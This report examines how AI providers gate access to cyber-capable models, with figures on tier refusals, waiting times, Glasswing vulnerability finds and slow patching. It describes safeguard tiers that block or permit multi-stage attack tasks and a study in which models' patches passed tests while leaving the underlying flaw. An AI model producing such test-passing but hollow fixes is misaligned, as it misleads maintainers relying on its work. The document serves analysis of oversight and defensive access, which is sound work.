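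These commitments concern the signatories' own organisations, so they do not require a hospital group or a testing firm to employ reviewers, answer alerts or report misuse. The January standards could affect deployers indirectly if they cover how a provider vets its customers. An auditor could then check whether the provider applies its access conditions as strictly to its largest accounts as to its smallest.

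## Who is shut out and what the conditions cost

Access conditions also keep out people who would have used the model well. A regional hospital that fails a provider's review still has to defend its network, possibly against attackers using a model without such conditions. Drug certification caused a similar problem when missing paperwork kept patients from getting clozapine.

### Refusals and waiting times

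In October 2026 Anthropic published five factors that could keep an organisation out of its cyber programme. Two of them, the legal environment and military, intelligence or police customers, were mentioned earlier. The other three were the organisation's main business, because the programme is for defence; whether Anthropic could confirm who the organisation was and what it did; and the tier it wanted.

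An applicant that fails verification can send better documents, but it can do little about its country's laws or its customer base. Anthropic named no countries and did not say how much police or military work was too much, so a company that sells forensic software could hardly have predicted whether it would be accepted. By 2 December Anthropic had dropped the list from its guidance.

In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By 2 December, it had separate targets of two days for Defense Access, about one week for a managed service, and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand was still causing delays. Specialized Access, which involves a joint US government review, had no target. Applicants that qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. But the nine-person testing firm could still wait three weeks or more to use the model for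 a hospital if it applied for Red Team Access first and the managed service afterwards.

Individuals can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that under Defense Access, Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 of 50 tasks on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. An independent researcher who wants to reproduce a complete attack therefore gets little help, while a dishonest employee at an approved firm gets the model's full capabilities for much of this work. Anthropic still blocks some Red Team requests in real time, such as requests to deploy ransomware, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

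Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it has refused, or how large they were and where they were based. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether small or foreign organisations fail more often. Press coverage won't provide this information, because approved companies advertise their status and rejected ones have good reason to keep quiet. In May, for example, the email-security company IRONSCALES announced itself as the first in its field to pass Anthropic's check, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

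### Applicants outside the United States

Foreign organisations face additional obstacles at the top tier. A European grid operator's testers who want Specialized Access have to describe their work to Anthropic and go through a review involving a foreign government. Their own government may not want them to share details of the grid's weaknesses. They also have to consider how long the access would last, since the US order of June 2026 cut off foreign nationals without warning.

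The lower tiers are easier to reach from abroad. Anthropic accepts ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and CREST accreditation, which organisations in many countries hold, and its published guidance does not require US government review below Specialized Access. In October it said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

### From 50 partners to open applications

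Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*), as well as Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*).

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, or maintained software that others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A regional hospital group would fall far short of that figure. Anthropic also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such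 tools. It had about 200 partners then, or one for every thousand in need if the total was 200,000.

The merger of 6 October let organisations and individuals outside Glasswing apply for Mythos models. Defense Access now accepts critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal water companies. These operators had waited six months longer than the first partners.

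### The case for broad access and the case for a narrow start

OpenAI started with a wider group. It launched its cyber programme as a pilot in February and on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that people could verify their identity and then request higher tiers by giving further proof that they were defenders. OpenAI wanted to make its tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. But according to a TechCrunch headline of 30 April, OpenAI was restricting access to its cyber model too, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos.

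Broad access is attractive because attackers don't need anyone's approval to look for flaws. A hospital may run software that its own staff wrote 15 years ago. No large technology company will examine that software, so the hospital's staff would have to. Delaying their access leaves them less time to do it. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If defenders have a nine-month lead and the hospital waits six months for access, it has three months left to find and repair its flaws.

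The case for starting with few customers is that a single approval can hurt or protect thousands of organisations, depending on who receives it. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, including those that could never have passed a review. Anthropic also said in June that it did not have strong enough safeguards to release such a model generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

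Anthropic had a good argument in April, when it had to choose a first group quickly, but the argument depends on the chosen companies making repairs promptly. While those companies work through their findings, everyone else is waiting with the same flaws and no access to the model.

### What the partners found

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so Anthropic calls it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

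Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic said it withheld details of unrepaired flaws because publishing them would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but partners could still publish how many flaws they have repaired.

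Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

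Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, the people who look after each project, without the outside firms' check.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By his count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count.

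Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed". The definition used also affects the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows only 15 more fixes between early September and early November. Over the same period, Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

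Maintainers were still patching flaws, but far more slowly than new ones were being found. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Between then and November, the list of candidate flaws grew by about 14,900, reports to maintainers by about 3,500 and patches by 532.

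Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting assessment. In September Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. An overworked volunteer who sorts reports by Claude's ratings would often start with the wrong ones.

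By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic. Garrity treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But this count can't show whether restricting Mythos prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### Guarding the model and repairing the flaws

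Anthropic's access conditions do little about the repair backlog. Applicants must show that they can protect logins, keys and devices. The published requirements don't cover how many engineers an applicant has to repair flaws, how long repairs usually take, or who would handle a flaw in a supplier's product.

Suppose the hospital group gets Defense Access, scans its systems and finds 300 real flaws. Of these, 200 are in products that only the suppliers can change. The group's own engineers can repair the other 100 at four a week, which takes 25 weeks. In the meantime, the list of flaws creates a new danger, because a thief who steals it will know where to break in, even if the group has guarded the model perfectly.

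The model can suggest repairs, but the hospital group needs someone who can judge them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access and Claude Opus 4.8 under the Cyber Verification Program on six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers concluded that skilled engineers who know the software still need to oversee the work.

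Repairs seem to go faster when the people scanning the code also own it. In May, CyberScoop reported Anthropic's figure that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a publicly available model. By then, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is rough because the software was different and many of the 2,100 may have been easy to repair. But a company scanning its own code can assign an engineer the same day, while a volunteer maintainer first has to check whether a stranger's report is true.

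A provider could ask applicants to say who will receive the findings and how quickly they repaired serious flaws last year. It could also limit new scans until the customer has dealt with the worst results of the previous scan. These capacity conditions would be useful, but by themselves they would exclude many of the small hospitals and volunteer projects that most need help.

### Why small organisations pay more

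Many compliance costs are the same whether a customer employs nine people or 90,000, because someone has to write the procedures, set up the devices and prepare the evidence. A bank probably already has a security certificate and a published annual report. Anthropic has kept the burden fairly light for smaller applicants, especially under Defense Access.

Real supervision would cost much more. An organisation needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each (168 ÷ 40) to have one person available at every hour of the week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. That is nearly half of the nine-person firm. A bank with 75 approved users may already have a security team on duty at night and pay almost nothing extra.

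Small firms could share reviewers. If 50 firms paid for a team of ten, each would pay for a fifth of one reviewer. The reviewers would not work for the person they were investigating, which would solve much of the problem of a nine-person firm reviewing itself. But they would see confidential material from all 50 firms, so their system would attract thieves. They would also have to phone the firm to find out whether a suspicious test was authorised, and someone there would have to answer.

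### Access to the results only

A small organisation may not need to use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs and can't prompt Mythos to write an exploit. A person must approve each patch.

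This suits a company with software engineers, but a hospital without any would do better with a managed service from an approved security firm that also helps with the repairs. The firm then has to meet the access conditions only once for all its clients. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also enlisted 11 firms to help defend industrial systems.

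Open-source projects need people's time most of all. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure them. The grants are partly for patching, but credits pay for use of the model, not for maintainers' time. If checking one report takes three hours, checking the 5,087 reports sent by November would take about 15,300 hours, or a year's work for ten people at 1,500 hours each. At $150,000 per person, that would cost $1.5 million. Writing and testing the repairs would cost more, and ten newcomers could not quickly learn the code of 680 projects, so much of the money should go to the existing maintainers. Anthropic's earlier $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations could pay for this work.
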